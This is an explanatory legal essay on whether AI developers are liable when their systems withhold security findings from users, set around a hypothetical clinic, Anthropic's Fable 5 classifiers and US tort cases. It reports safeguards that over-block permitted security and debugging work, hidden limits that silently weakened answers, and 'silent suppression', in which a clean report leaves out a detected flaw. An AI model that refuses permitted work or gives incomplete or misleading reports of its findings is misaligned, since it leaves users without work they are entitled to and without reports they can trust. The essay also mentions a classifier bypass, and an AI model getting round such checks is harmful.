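# Legal exposure for AI systems designed to withhold safety-relevant findings from users

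## How an AI system can find a danger and not report it

Some AI systems can detect a danger in material that a user gives them, such as a security flaw in the user's own software, but are designed not to report it. Developers usually design them this way because the same information would help someone break into the software. Legal exposure here is the risk that a user who later suffers the harm sues the developer and wins. In the United States, such a claim would arise mostly under state law, as negligence, professional malpractice, product liability, breach of contract or fraud, all of which courts developed long before software could review a user's material.

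A safety-relevant finding is information an AI system has detected that would help a user avoid harm. The usual example is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that someone could use to break into it, damage it or take data from it. Developers limit what users can get from a model by training it differently, filtering requests and answers, or controlling who has access. Any such measure is called a capability restriction.

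### A dental clinic and four designs

In a hypothetical case, a dental clinic asks an AI coding assistant to review its booking system, and the model detects a flaw that exposes patient records. Fixing the flaw would cost $4,000. If it isn't fixed, the chance of a breach is 5% each year, and the chance of at least one breach over five years is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A breach would cost the clinic $600,000, so the expected loss is $30,000 a year (0.05 × $600,000). The repair would pay for itself in about seven weeks, so a clinic that knew these figures would pay for it.

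Whether the user learns of a flaw depends on how the developer designed the assistant. In a full answer, the assistant describes the flaw. In a visible refusal, it declines the request, or hands it to a weaker model, and tells the user so. In silent suppression, it withholds the finding or weakens its answer without telling the user. Capability removal happens earlier, during training, and produces a model that cannot find that kind of flaw.

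| Design | What happens to the flaw | What the clinic sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The model detects it and reports it | A description of the flaw and a suggested repair |
| Visible refusal | The system stops, or a weaker model takes over the review | A notice of the block or the switch, perhaps followed by the weaker model's review |
| Silent suppression | The model detects it and the answer leaves it out | "No serious problems found" |
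| Capability removal | The model never detects it | A review without the flaw, possibly in the very same words |

The clinic cannot tell silent suppression from capability removal by reading the screen. In silent suppression, the system had the information and the developer's design withheld it, whereas after capability removal the system never had it. A visible refusal also leaves the clinic without a finding, but the clinic knows it has not had the review it asked for and can get one elsewhere.

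### Why developers hold vulnerabilities back

Vulnerability finding is dual use, meaning it can help both defenders and attackers. A clinic needs to know where the flaw in its code is to fix it, and a thief can use the same information to break in. A model reading the code has little basis for telling them apart, since a thief can paste in somebody else's code and claim to own it. In a post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says the difference lies in context, meaning who is doing the work and with what authority. Attackers can also sometimes work out an exploit, which is a working method of attack, from a published vulnerability report or from the patch that repairs a flaw.

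Anthropic usually favours disclosing vulnerabilities. It cites the long-held view among security specialists that publishing flaws responsibly helps the people who fix software more than it helps attackers, and notes that the US government takes the same position. The argument for withholding is therefore limited to the few models that can find flaws nothing else on the market can find, because opening this ability to everyone would give attackers a new ability.

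### The safety classifier

The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The public version differs mainly in its safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen exchanges between the user and the main model and block those that look dangerous.

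Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the two models, describes a two-stage process. A probe screens all traffic by reading the main model's internal activations, the numerical states it produces as it processes text. Anything the probe flags goes to a trained language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges, added disguised versions and machine-generated attacks, and gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out on its own.

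Every classifier sometimes blocks harmless requests and sometimes allows harmful ones, and its developer has to choose which mistake to make more often. Anthropic deliberately has its classifier block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch because this let it offer the model's other abilities widely, though it knew the extra refusals would frustrate users. It tightened the classifier again that same month after researchers at Amazon found a way around it, which also led to brief US export controls. The new version stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more innocent coding and debugging.

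When an AI system withholds a useful finding from a user because of its safety margin, it is working as designed. The developer foresaw such losses and accepted them to catch more attacks, which will matter for any claim that it acted unreasonably. The user can use this as evidence that the developer foresaw the loss, but it will also help the developer, who can give a court its reasons for the trade-off.

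### What Fable 5 blocks

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited use includes ransomware, malware and other work that helps attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers are meant to block all of it. High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits or breaking into a system to test its defences, is work done by both authorised professional testers and criminals. Anthropic expects to block this too until it has better ways to ensure that only legitimate users have access. Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of it but still blocks a large fraction, because much of it falls inside the safety margin. Benign use, such as debugging, secure coding and repairing simple or already identified flaws, should be allowed, and blocking it is a false positive.

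The clinic's request could be high-risk or low-risk dual use, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Anthropic lists "high-uplift" vulnerability finding as high-risk, which means finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. A block is the intended result if the flaw is subtle, but if the clinic's programmer made a common mistake, finding it is low-risk and would be blocked only because of the margin.

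This test is relative, so whether a finding meets it can change as other models improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around its safeguards gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A trick that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but it would rate zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

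### What the user sees when Fable 5 blocks a request

Fable 5's cyber blocks are visible refusals. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varies considerably. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of the attempts hit a block and continued on Opus 4.8. Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the current Fable 5.2, warns users to expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, so the clinic's code could trigger a block even if the clinic's question were harmless.

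The clinic learns from the notice that the models have switched, but not that there is a flaw, since the subject of a request can trigger a classifier before anyone has found anything. Opus 4.8 then reviews the booking system in Fable's place. Because Opus 4.8 is widely available, the high-uplift flaws that Anthropic most wants Fable 5 to withhold are, more or less by definition, flaws that Opus 4.8 is likely to miss. The clinic could therefore receive a notice about the change of model and a clean report.

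Whether the clinic learns of a refusal also depends on how it reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the notice appears in the conversation, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. If a software company builds a product on Anthropic's programming interface, the system by default blocks the request and returns a reason to the company, which has to set up any handoff itself. A clinic that bought its coding assistant from such a company will hear of the refusal only if the company passes the message on. If the company doesn't, the clinic would have both the company and Anthropic to blame.

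Safeguards sometimes block a model late in its work. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to build attacks on a web browser's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026), an angry blog post by a software engineer, describes something similar in everyday use. The engineer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for easy security improvements to a product under the engineer's own control. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, and the engineer had already seen the finding when the safeguards cut the work short. The engineer then turned to a freely downloadable model from another developer, which confirmed the flaw and helped to repair it. This is one person's account.

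OpenAI, like Anthropic, restricts this kind of work. When OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was withholding full automated access and reserving high-risk cyber uses for vetted professionals. OpenAI warned that its automated monitors might also affect developers doing ordinary security work.

A developer can also give users the findings without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that Enterprise customers have been able to scan code they own with Mythos 5 since August 2026. They receive a list of vulnerabilities with suggested repairs, but cannot query the model directly. A clinic on an Enterprise plan would get the full answer from Mythos 5, but a clinic with an ordinary subscription would not.

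### Attempts to remove the capability

A model that could not find vulnerabilities would not need a classifier to hide them, and Anthropic has taken some steps toward such a model. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber abilities relative to its other skills. It deliberately left cyber tasks out of the training for Opus 5, released in July.

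The omission from training had little effect on Opus 5's ability to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* attributes the model's large improvement on cyber tasks to its greater general ability. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5 (Quartz, 2026). The models differed substantially only at the next step, where Opus 5 produced working exploits in 4 challenges and Mythos 5 in 13. This is not very surprising, because a vulnerability is a kind of bug, and a model that gets better at reading code will get better at finding bugs. Actively training the skill away might remove more of it than leaving the subject out of training, but would probably damage the model's ordinary programming too.

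With Opus 5, Anthropic instead let every user scan source code for vulnerabilities, while still blocking exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs. Since July 2026, the clinic could therefore have got a nearly full answer from Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. However, requests that Fable blocks on cybersecurity grounds still go to Opus 4.8.

### The invisible limits on AI development

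The closest thing to silent suppression that a leading lab has acknowledged concerned a different subject, requests for help building frontier language models, the most advanced systems of the kind that Anthropic itself sells. Anthropic addressed these requests in one paragraph of the original 319-page system card for Fable 5, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the day after the launch. Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on such requests, for instance on the design of specialised chips or of the systems that carry out a model's initial training. Unlike its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, these limits "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer the requests itself, but less well, rather than passing them to another model.

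Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains only a small part of the model, or a small addition to it. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces a further extract in which Anthropic expected the model to behave otherwise much as usual and keep responding helpfully. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

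The reaction was quick and hostile. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the critics included AI safety specialists who normally side with the company. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote of "secret sabotage". Some critics objected to any limit on AI research, but the complaint relevant to liability was that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't.

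Anthropic backed down on June 10, one day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Flagged requests would now pass visibly to Opus 4.8, and software using the API would receive a reason for each refusal, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The restriction stayed in place. Anthropic added in the revised system card that early prototypes of the hidden limits had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which suggests that it is not easy to secretly weaken one of a model's abilities without affecting others.

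These invisible limits did not cover security findings. Fable 5's cyber restrictions were visible from the first day, and the original passage contrasted the two. The episode does not show a lab hiding a vulnerability from the user whose code contained it, and the clinic's "no serious problems found" is still hypothetical. The episode does show that a developer can weaken answers on a chosen subject without any sign on the screen, and that one did so in a product on general sale. Users learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it, and a developer that disclosed nothing would be much harder to catch.

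### What the clinic would have to prove

Suppose the breach happens and the clinic sues. Its most obvious claim is negligence, which has four elements. The plaintiff, the party bringing the case, must prove that each is more likely than not. The first is that the developer owed the clinic a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect a particular person from a particular kind of harm. The second is breach, meaning that the developer did less than a reasonable developer would have done in its place. The third is causation, meaning that the loss would not have happened without the developer's failure, and that the two are connected closely enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. The fourth is damage of a kind that negligence covers. The $600,000 may not qualify, because under the economic loss rule negligence usually does not cover purely financial harm.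 English courts use much the same four elements.

Negligence is part of tort, the law of civil wrongs. The law imposes tort duties, which people can owe even to strangers, while contract duties come from what the parties agreed. Tort damages aim to put the plaintiff back where it stood before the wrong, whereas contract damages aim to give it the value of what the other side promised. The clinic accepted the assistant's terms of service, so it may be able to sue in both tort and contract, subject to any exclusions in those terms. Its patients have no agreement with the developer, so they would generally have to rely on tort if they sued over their leaked records.

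As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a developer is liable for an AI system that suppressed a finding about a user's own material. The lack of rulings is weak evidence either way, because the safeguards in question are only months old, a user who isn't told that an answer was weakened would have no reason to complain, and settlements and private arbitration set no precedent. A judge hearing the clinic's case today would have to reason from older decisions about people who knew of a danger, or had agreed to look for one, and didn't report it.

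## When silence counts as negligence

The clinic's first difficulty is that negligence law does not usually require anyone to speak up. A bystander who sees a stranger walking toward an open manhole can keep quiet without legal consequences, even if a shout would prevent the fall. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), Pennsylvania's highest court applied this rule to a mine operator whose visitor drowned in a deep, water-filled trench. The visitor's widow alleged that the operator had goaded him into jumping and then did nothing to rescue him. The court dismissed her claim because her husband was an adult who had chosen to jump and the operator had no legal duty to pull him out.

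Judges have defended the rule because it protects liberty and because it is hard to say which of a hundred silent bystanders should pay. The exceptions appear in the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatements don't bind courts, but American judges often adopt their wording. Under section 37 of the third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, a person who has not created a risk owes no duty of care unless an exception applies. The clinic would therefore have to show that the developer created the danger, had a special relationship with the clinic, or undertook to protect it. Any of these can create a duty to warn, a legal obligation to tell someone about a danger.

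English law starts from the same rule. French and German criminal law, by contrast, punish people who fail to help someone in danger when they could easily do so. But those offences concern emergencies such as accidents, so they would be a poor fit for a flaw in a booking system.

### Creating the danger

Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person or company whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that AI systems have no legal personality or duties, and so incur no direct liability. A court would instead look at how the developer trained the model, built the filter and chose the words on the screen.

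An assistant that leaves the flaw out of its answer has not created it, because the flaw was in the booking system before the clinic asked. The developer's position would be weaker if the same assistant had written the booking system. Under section 39, a person whose conduct has created a continuing risk characteristic of that conduct must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if the conduct was blameless. Security flaws are a characteristic risk of writing software. A developer whose model wrote the flaw, and whose filter later stopped the model from reporting it, could hardly claim that it played no part in creating the risk. No court appears to have applied section 39 this way.

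A misleading answer can also create a danger. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), officials at several California school districts allegedly wrote glowing references for a teacher despite knowing of complaints about sexual misconduct. Another school hired the teacher, who allegedly molested a 13-year-old student. The California Supreme Court allowed the student's claim to proceed. The officials had no general duty to tell the new school what they knew, but once they chose to describe the teacher, they had a duty not to mislead if doing so created a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury.

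A report of "no serious problems found" resembles the glowing reference because it gives the clinic reason to believe something false. A visible refusal is more like a letter that gives only the dates of employment. The analogy is limited because the school officials knew about the complaints, whereas no employee of the developer knew about the clinic's flaw. The court also confined the duty to physical injury.

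### Special relationships

American courts also impose duties of protection in certain relationships. The third Restatement's list includes carriers and their passengers, innkeepers and their guests, schools and their students, and landlords and their tenants. It does not include software companies and their users, although courts can add to it.

A duty can also come from a relationship with the person who poses the danger. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient at a university hospital in Berkeley told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom he did not name but whom the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist had the campus police detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later the patient killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist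 who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning the victim or calling the police. The therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to create this duty, even though the therapist had no relationship with Tarasoff.

The same court soon limited this duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, but not which one. He killed a child within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim.

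*Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) sets out how California courts now decide such cases. Three young athletes, whose coach had sexually abused them, sued the sport's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee. The court said a judge must first decide whether a special relationship, or some comparable circumstance, creates a duty to protect. If it does, the judge then considers whether policy reasons should limit that duty, using factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). These include how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the defendant's conduct was, and how much a duty would burden the defendant and the wider community. The claim could go ahead against USA Taekwondo, which had the power to control the coach, but not against the Olympic Committee.

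The order of these steps hurts the clinic. The clinic's strongest facts are that the harm was foreseeable and that a sentence on the screen would have prevented it. After *Brown*, those facts matter in California only if a relationship, or something like it, has already created a duty to protect.

When the California court recognised a special relationship between universities and their students in 2018, it considered whether one party depended on the other and whether the other had control. The clinic could argue that it depends on a model it cannot inspect, and that the developer alone controls whether it sees a finding. But unlike a passenger on a moving train, the clinic can leave the arrangement by dropping the assistant and hiring a human reviewer, so an ordinary subscription would probably not create a special relationship. A customer whose systems the developer scans continuously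 would have a better argument, though the developer could still reply at the second step that reporting every flaw to every user would endanger the community.

### The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State suits

Several dozen plaintiffs are asking a federal court in California to extend *Tarasoff* to an AI developer. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home and then six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts 27 wounded. The shooter had used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and OpenAI has admitted that it banned the account because of that use (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The shooter then opened a second account.

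The two sides disagree about what happened inside OpenAI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting, and that an internal safety team recommended sending the chat logs to the police. They also allege that in June 2025 company leaders vetoed the recommendation and only deactivated the account. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies that Lehane took part in the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologised for the failure to report the account, but his apology does not establish that the company had a legal duty to report it.

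British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit on September 21, 2026. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, after seven in April and thirty on September 2. The province wants OpenAI to cover public costs including policing, health care and a replacement school. Its first claim, negligent failure to warn law enforcement, relies on *Tarasoff*. It also claims negligent undertaking, alleging that OpenAI publicly took on the job of detecting threats and referring them to the authorities, then did it carelessly. As Sharma notes, no court has decided whether the *Tarasoff* duty applies to an AI provider, and the province may struggle to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI's promises.

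OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It says the witnesses and records are there and the province's courts are best placed to apply provincial law. This argument does not address whether OpenAI had a duty to warn, a question the company had not answered in any of the cases as of September 22. The suits were still going in early December, when a judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If the court sends the cases to Canada, they may never produce a California ruling on an AI developer's duty to warn.

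OpenAI faces similar suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one, arguing that it could not have known about the planned attack and had no legal duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). No court appears to have ruled on the duty to warn in these suits. OpenAI's argument that it could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where it had already banned the account.

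These plaintiffs all argue that OpenAI should have warned someone else about a user. That duty is harder to establish than a duty to tell a user about the user's own system. To report a user, a company has to predict what that person will do, break the confidentiality of a private conversation and accept that it will sometimes send the police to someone harmless. Under *Thompson*, it may also need to know who the victim will be. In the clinic's case, the flaw already exists, the person at risk is the one asking the question, and telling a real owner about the flaw breaches nobody's confidence.

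In other respects the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger case than the clinic. They are suing over deaths and injuries, which negligence law plainly covers, and they allege that people at OpenAI read the warning signs. Calling the police would also not have helped an attacker. A ruling on the duty to warn in their case would therefore not decide the clinic's claim, whichever side won.

### Undertaking to protect the user

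The clinic's best way to establish a duty is to show an undertaking, which means voluntarily starting a protective service. Section 323 of the second Restatement requires reasonable care from anyone who takes on a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect another's "person or things". They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk, or if the harm happened because the other person relied on them. Section 42 of the third Restatement keeps both grounds for liability.

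Sections 324A and 43 extend the duty to third parties, such as the clinic's patients. They also add a ground that applies when the defendant has taken over a duty that someone else owed to the third party. A clinic that uses the assistant as one check among several has kept its own duty to look after patient records. If the assistant's review is the only one the clinic gets, its patients could argue that the developer took over part of that duty.

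A court would first have to identify what service the assistant provided. Helping to word an invoice is not an undertaking to protect anybody, but an assistant that accepts a request to check a booking system for security problems and returns a report is doing much the same job as a human reviewer. The developer might argue that it undertook only to offer a general writing and coding tool, though that argument would be weaker if the developer had advertised security reviews.

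Increased risk is a strict requirement because the risk is measured against what it would have been if the developer had never become involved, not if it had done the job well. The clinic faces a 5% chance of a breach each year without any review and the same chance after a review that leaves out the flaw, so the review has not increased its risk. But suppose the clinic had planned to hire a security tester with a 70% chance of finding the flaw. The test would have cut the risk to 1.5% a year (0.05 × 0.3). If the clean report persuades the clinic to cancel the test, the risk stays at 5%, more than three times what it would have been with the test. For most users, increased risk and reliance will therefore depend on the same evidence of what the user would have done without the report's reassurance.

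Courts have long accepted that people can rely on silence. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway had stationed a watchman at a busy crossing, though no law required it to. One day the watchman gave no warning, or gave it too late, and a train struck a truck. A federal appeals court held the railway liable to an injured passenger in the truck, who knew about the watchman and had taken his silence to mean that no train was coming. Someone who did not know about the watchman could not have relied on that practice.

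In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark, and seawater ruined its cargo. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to provide the light, but that once sailors relied on it, the Coast Guard had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it was out. An AI system that silently suppresses a finding deprives the clinic of the kind of warning that a visible refusal would give.

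| Design | Is the clinic likely to rely on the answer? | Claim based on an undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Yes, but the answer contains the flaw | None for withholding |
| Visible refusal with no further review | No | Very weak |
| Visible refusal, then a clean report from a weaker model | Perhaps, despite the notice | Weak, but stronger if the notice is vague |
| Silent suppression | Yes | The strongest of the five |
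| Capability removal | Yes | Depends on what the developer promised about the review |

The clinic cannot tell a review produced after capability removal from one produced by silent suppression, so it would rely on both equally, but the developer's failure is different in each case. After capability removal, the model may have done the review as well as it could, like a human reviewer who has never studied cryptography. The clinic would then have to argue that the developer should not have offered security reviews at all, or should have said what they could not cover. With silent suppression, the model did the review successfully and the developer's filter removed the result.

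If the clinic bought its assistant from another software company that did not pass on the developer's notice, the clinic is in the same position as under silent suppression. The developer could say that it notified the software company as agreed. The clinic would probably have a stronger claim against the software company, which would have to explain why it sold an incomplete review as a complete one.

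English courts call such an undertaking an assumption of responsibility. They also recognise a related duty that fits silent suppression unusually well. In *Tindall v. Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a driver who had crashed on black ice was signalling to other motorists to slow down. The police arrived and put up a warning sign, but later removed it and left while the ice was still on the road. Two people died in a collision soon afterwards. The UK Supreme Court held that the police owed them no duty, because nothing showed that the officers knew or should have known that the driver had been warning others. But it accepted that someone may have to help another person if they know or should know that the person needs help and that they have deterred others from giving it. A clean report could deter the clinic from asking a human tester. The clinic would still have to show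 that the developer knew or should have known of both the danger and this effect.

Both Restatements limit these duties to physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to tangible property. That requirement would be easy to meet if the flaw disabled an X-ray machine and injured a patient, but claims for leaked records and lost income would raise the economic loss rule.

### Doctors who examine for someone else

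The closest decided cases concern doctors whom an employer or insurer pays to examine a job applicant. Under the older view, the doctor worked for the employer and owed the applicant little beyond not injuring them during the examination. In *Lotspeich v. Chance Vought Aircraft*, a 1963 Texas case, a company's X-ray showed signs of tuberculosis in an applicant, and nobody told her. The court found no duty to tell her.

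Many courts have since held that doctors must disclose abnormal findings even to people who are not their patients in the usual sense. In *Daly v. United States* (1991), a federal appeals court applying Washington law held that a doctor should have told a man about a lung abnormality on his pre-employment X-ray. In *Reed v. Bojarski* (2001), an X-ray of a young job applicant showed a possible sign of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The examining doctor sent the results to the firm that had arranged the examination but did not tell the applicant, who later died of the disease. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the doctor had to inform him directly and could not pass that duty to the firm by contract.

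In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2004), a radiologist reported a job applicant's abnormal X-ray to the company that had ordered it, but the applicant learned only months later that she had lung cancer. The Arizona Supreme Court held that the radiologist owed her a duty of care even though they had no ordinary doctor-patient relationship, partly because the radiologist had undertaken to read her X-ray. The court left a jury to decide whether reasonable care required telling her directly or whether reporting to the company was enough.

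These cases help the clinic. In them, an expert examined the plaintiff, found something serious and could have passed it on with almost no effort, and the plaintiff naturally took silence as good news. The clinic is in an even better position than the job applicants were, because it requested the review itself and may have paid for it. The developer cannot say that it was working for someone else, unless the clinic got the assistant through another company.

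A 1972 California decision, *Coffee v. McDonnell-Douglas Corp.*, weakens the objection a developer could raise that nobody at the company knew about the flaw. An aircraft maker tested a pilot's blood before hiring him, and the result suggested a serious illness. The company's office routine sent the report to the files before any doctor had read it, and the pilot later learned that he had bone marrow cancer. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company. The company did not have to test the pilot's blood, but once it did, it had to handle the result with reasonable care. A filter that removes a finding before anyone reads it resembles that office routine, except that a developer would have built the filter to keep findings from being read.

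To bring such evidence into court, Mukherjee and Chang propose letting judges use a system's observable behaviour as a stand-in for human fault. Its predictions would be evidence of foresight, and its safety design would be evidence of the standard of care. A log showing that the model identified the flaw and that a filter then deleted the finding would count against the developer. This is only a proposal, but even without it the clinic could offer such a log as ordinary evidence of how the product worked.

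The analogy fails because the recipients differ. A doctor knows whose chest is on the film, and telling that person about a tumour does not help anyone harm others. With code, the developer often cannot tell an owner from a thief, and the same finding could help either. The courts in the medical cases did not have to weigh that danger. Those cases also involved sickness and death rather than lost money, and judges could measure the silence against the standards of a licensed profession. Auditors may be a closer match, because companies hire them to examine the companies' own records. The medical cases still give the clinic a good answer to the claim that someone who examines another person's affairs is free to keep quiet about what they find, but they do not establish that the developer was wrong to keep quiet about this flaw.

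### How much care is reasonable

If a court finds a duty, the clinic still has to prove breach. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York harbour while the employee who should have been on board was away. Under Hand's test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Juries rarely use the formula, since judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonable person would have done, but it shows which facts matter.

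For the clinic's flaw, P × L is $30,000 a year. Once the model has found the flaw, reporting it costs the developer almost nothing. Even if B includes the $4,000 the clinic would spend on the repair, B is far below $30,000. If every user were a clinic checking its own code, withholding the finding would be plainly unreasonable.

Some users are thieves, however, and the developer has to choose one policy for everyone whose request looks the same. Suppose a share *a* of these requests comes from attackers, and that an attacker who learns of a flaw has a 50% chance of causing a $600,000 breach that would not otherwise have happened. Each informed attacker then adds $300,000 of expected harm. If every honest user would repair the flaw, the average figures per request for the first year are:

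B = $4,000 × (1 − a) + $300,000 × a

P × L = $30,000 × (1 − a)

| Share of attackers (*a*) | B | P × L | Does the formula favour reporting the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| 1% | $6,960 | $29,700 | Yes |
| 8% | $27,680 | $27,600 | About even |
| 10% | $33,600 | $27,000 | No |

The developer would have good grounds for including harm to strangers in B, because section 291 of the second Restatement weighs a risk against the utility of the conduct that creates it, and protecting other people is part of a filter's utility. But it would also need evidence. The developer can estimate the share of attackers from its own records, whereas the clinic would have to obtain those records through the court.

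The result depends heavily on how much the finding adds to what an attacker could already do. If other tools can easily find the flaw, the extra harm from each informed attacker might be $30,000 instead of $300,000, and the break-even share of attackers rises from about 8% to 46%. This is a problem for a developer with a wide safety margin, which also blocks reports of flaws that other models can find. If a hundred similar businesses use the flawed software, an attacker could do a hundred times as much damage, and the break-even share falls below one in a thousand. That figure assumes that honest users repair only their own copies. If they tell the maintainer, who then fixes the software for everyone, the benefits of reporting grow too.

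In a negligence case the plaintiff chooses which missing precaution to criticise. The clinic would do better to argue that the developer should have included a notice that the system had restricted its answer than to argue that it should have reported the flaw. Suppose half of the clinics that saw such a notice would pay a human reviewer $2,000 to find the flaw and then $4,000 for the repair. The average burden is $3,000 per clinic (0.5 × $6,000), and the average saving is $15,000 in the first year (0.5 × $30,000). The notice need not reveal the flaw, or even that there is one, so an attacker would learn little from it. The developer might argue that a notice helps attackers test ways around the filter, but it would have to show that this harm was large.

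Silently suppressing a finding is much harder to defend than visibly refusing to share it, even if the developer is right that sharing it would be unsafe. The risk to strangers can justify withholding the details of a flaw, but it does not justify reporting that there are no serious problems.

A developer might also point out that its competitors withhold the same findings. Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

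Both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict high-risk security work, so a developer could show that withholding some findings is normal, but it would have more trouble showing that hiding the restriction is normal. Fable 5's cyber blocks were visible from release, and Anthropic dropped its invisible limits on AI development a day later. If other developers also disclose their restrictions, a plaintiff could cite industry custom as evidence that a hidden filter fell short of reasonable care.

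## What the auditor and inspector cases imply

An AI system reviewing the clinic's code is more like an auditor than a doctor. Courts have spent more than a century deciding what auditors owe when a clean report turns out to be wrong. They have applied similar reasoning to ship inspectors and, more recently, to firms that test computer security.

### What an auditor promises

Under American and international standards, an auditor gathers enough evidence for "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one that could change a reader's decisions, and then gives an opinion. The opinion does not guarantee that the accounts are correct. Auditors check samples of transactions, so a careful audit can still miss a well-hidden fraud.

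In *Re Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896), a mill's manager had exaggerated its stock for years, and the auditors had accepted his signed figures. The English Court of Appeal held that they were not liable, because auditors could trust an apparently honest manager if nothing had made them suspicious. One judge said that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". Auditors must now do more to check stock themselves, but they still aren't liable merely for missing something.

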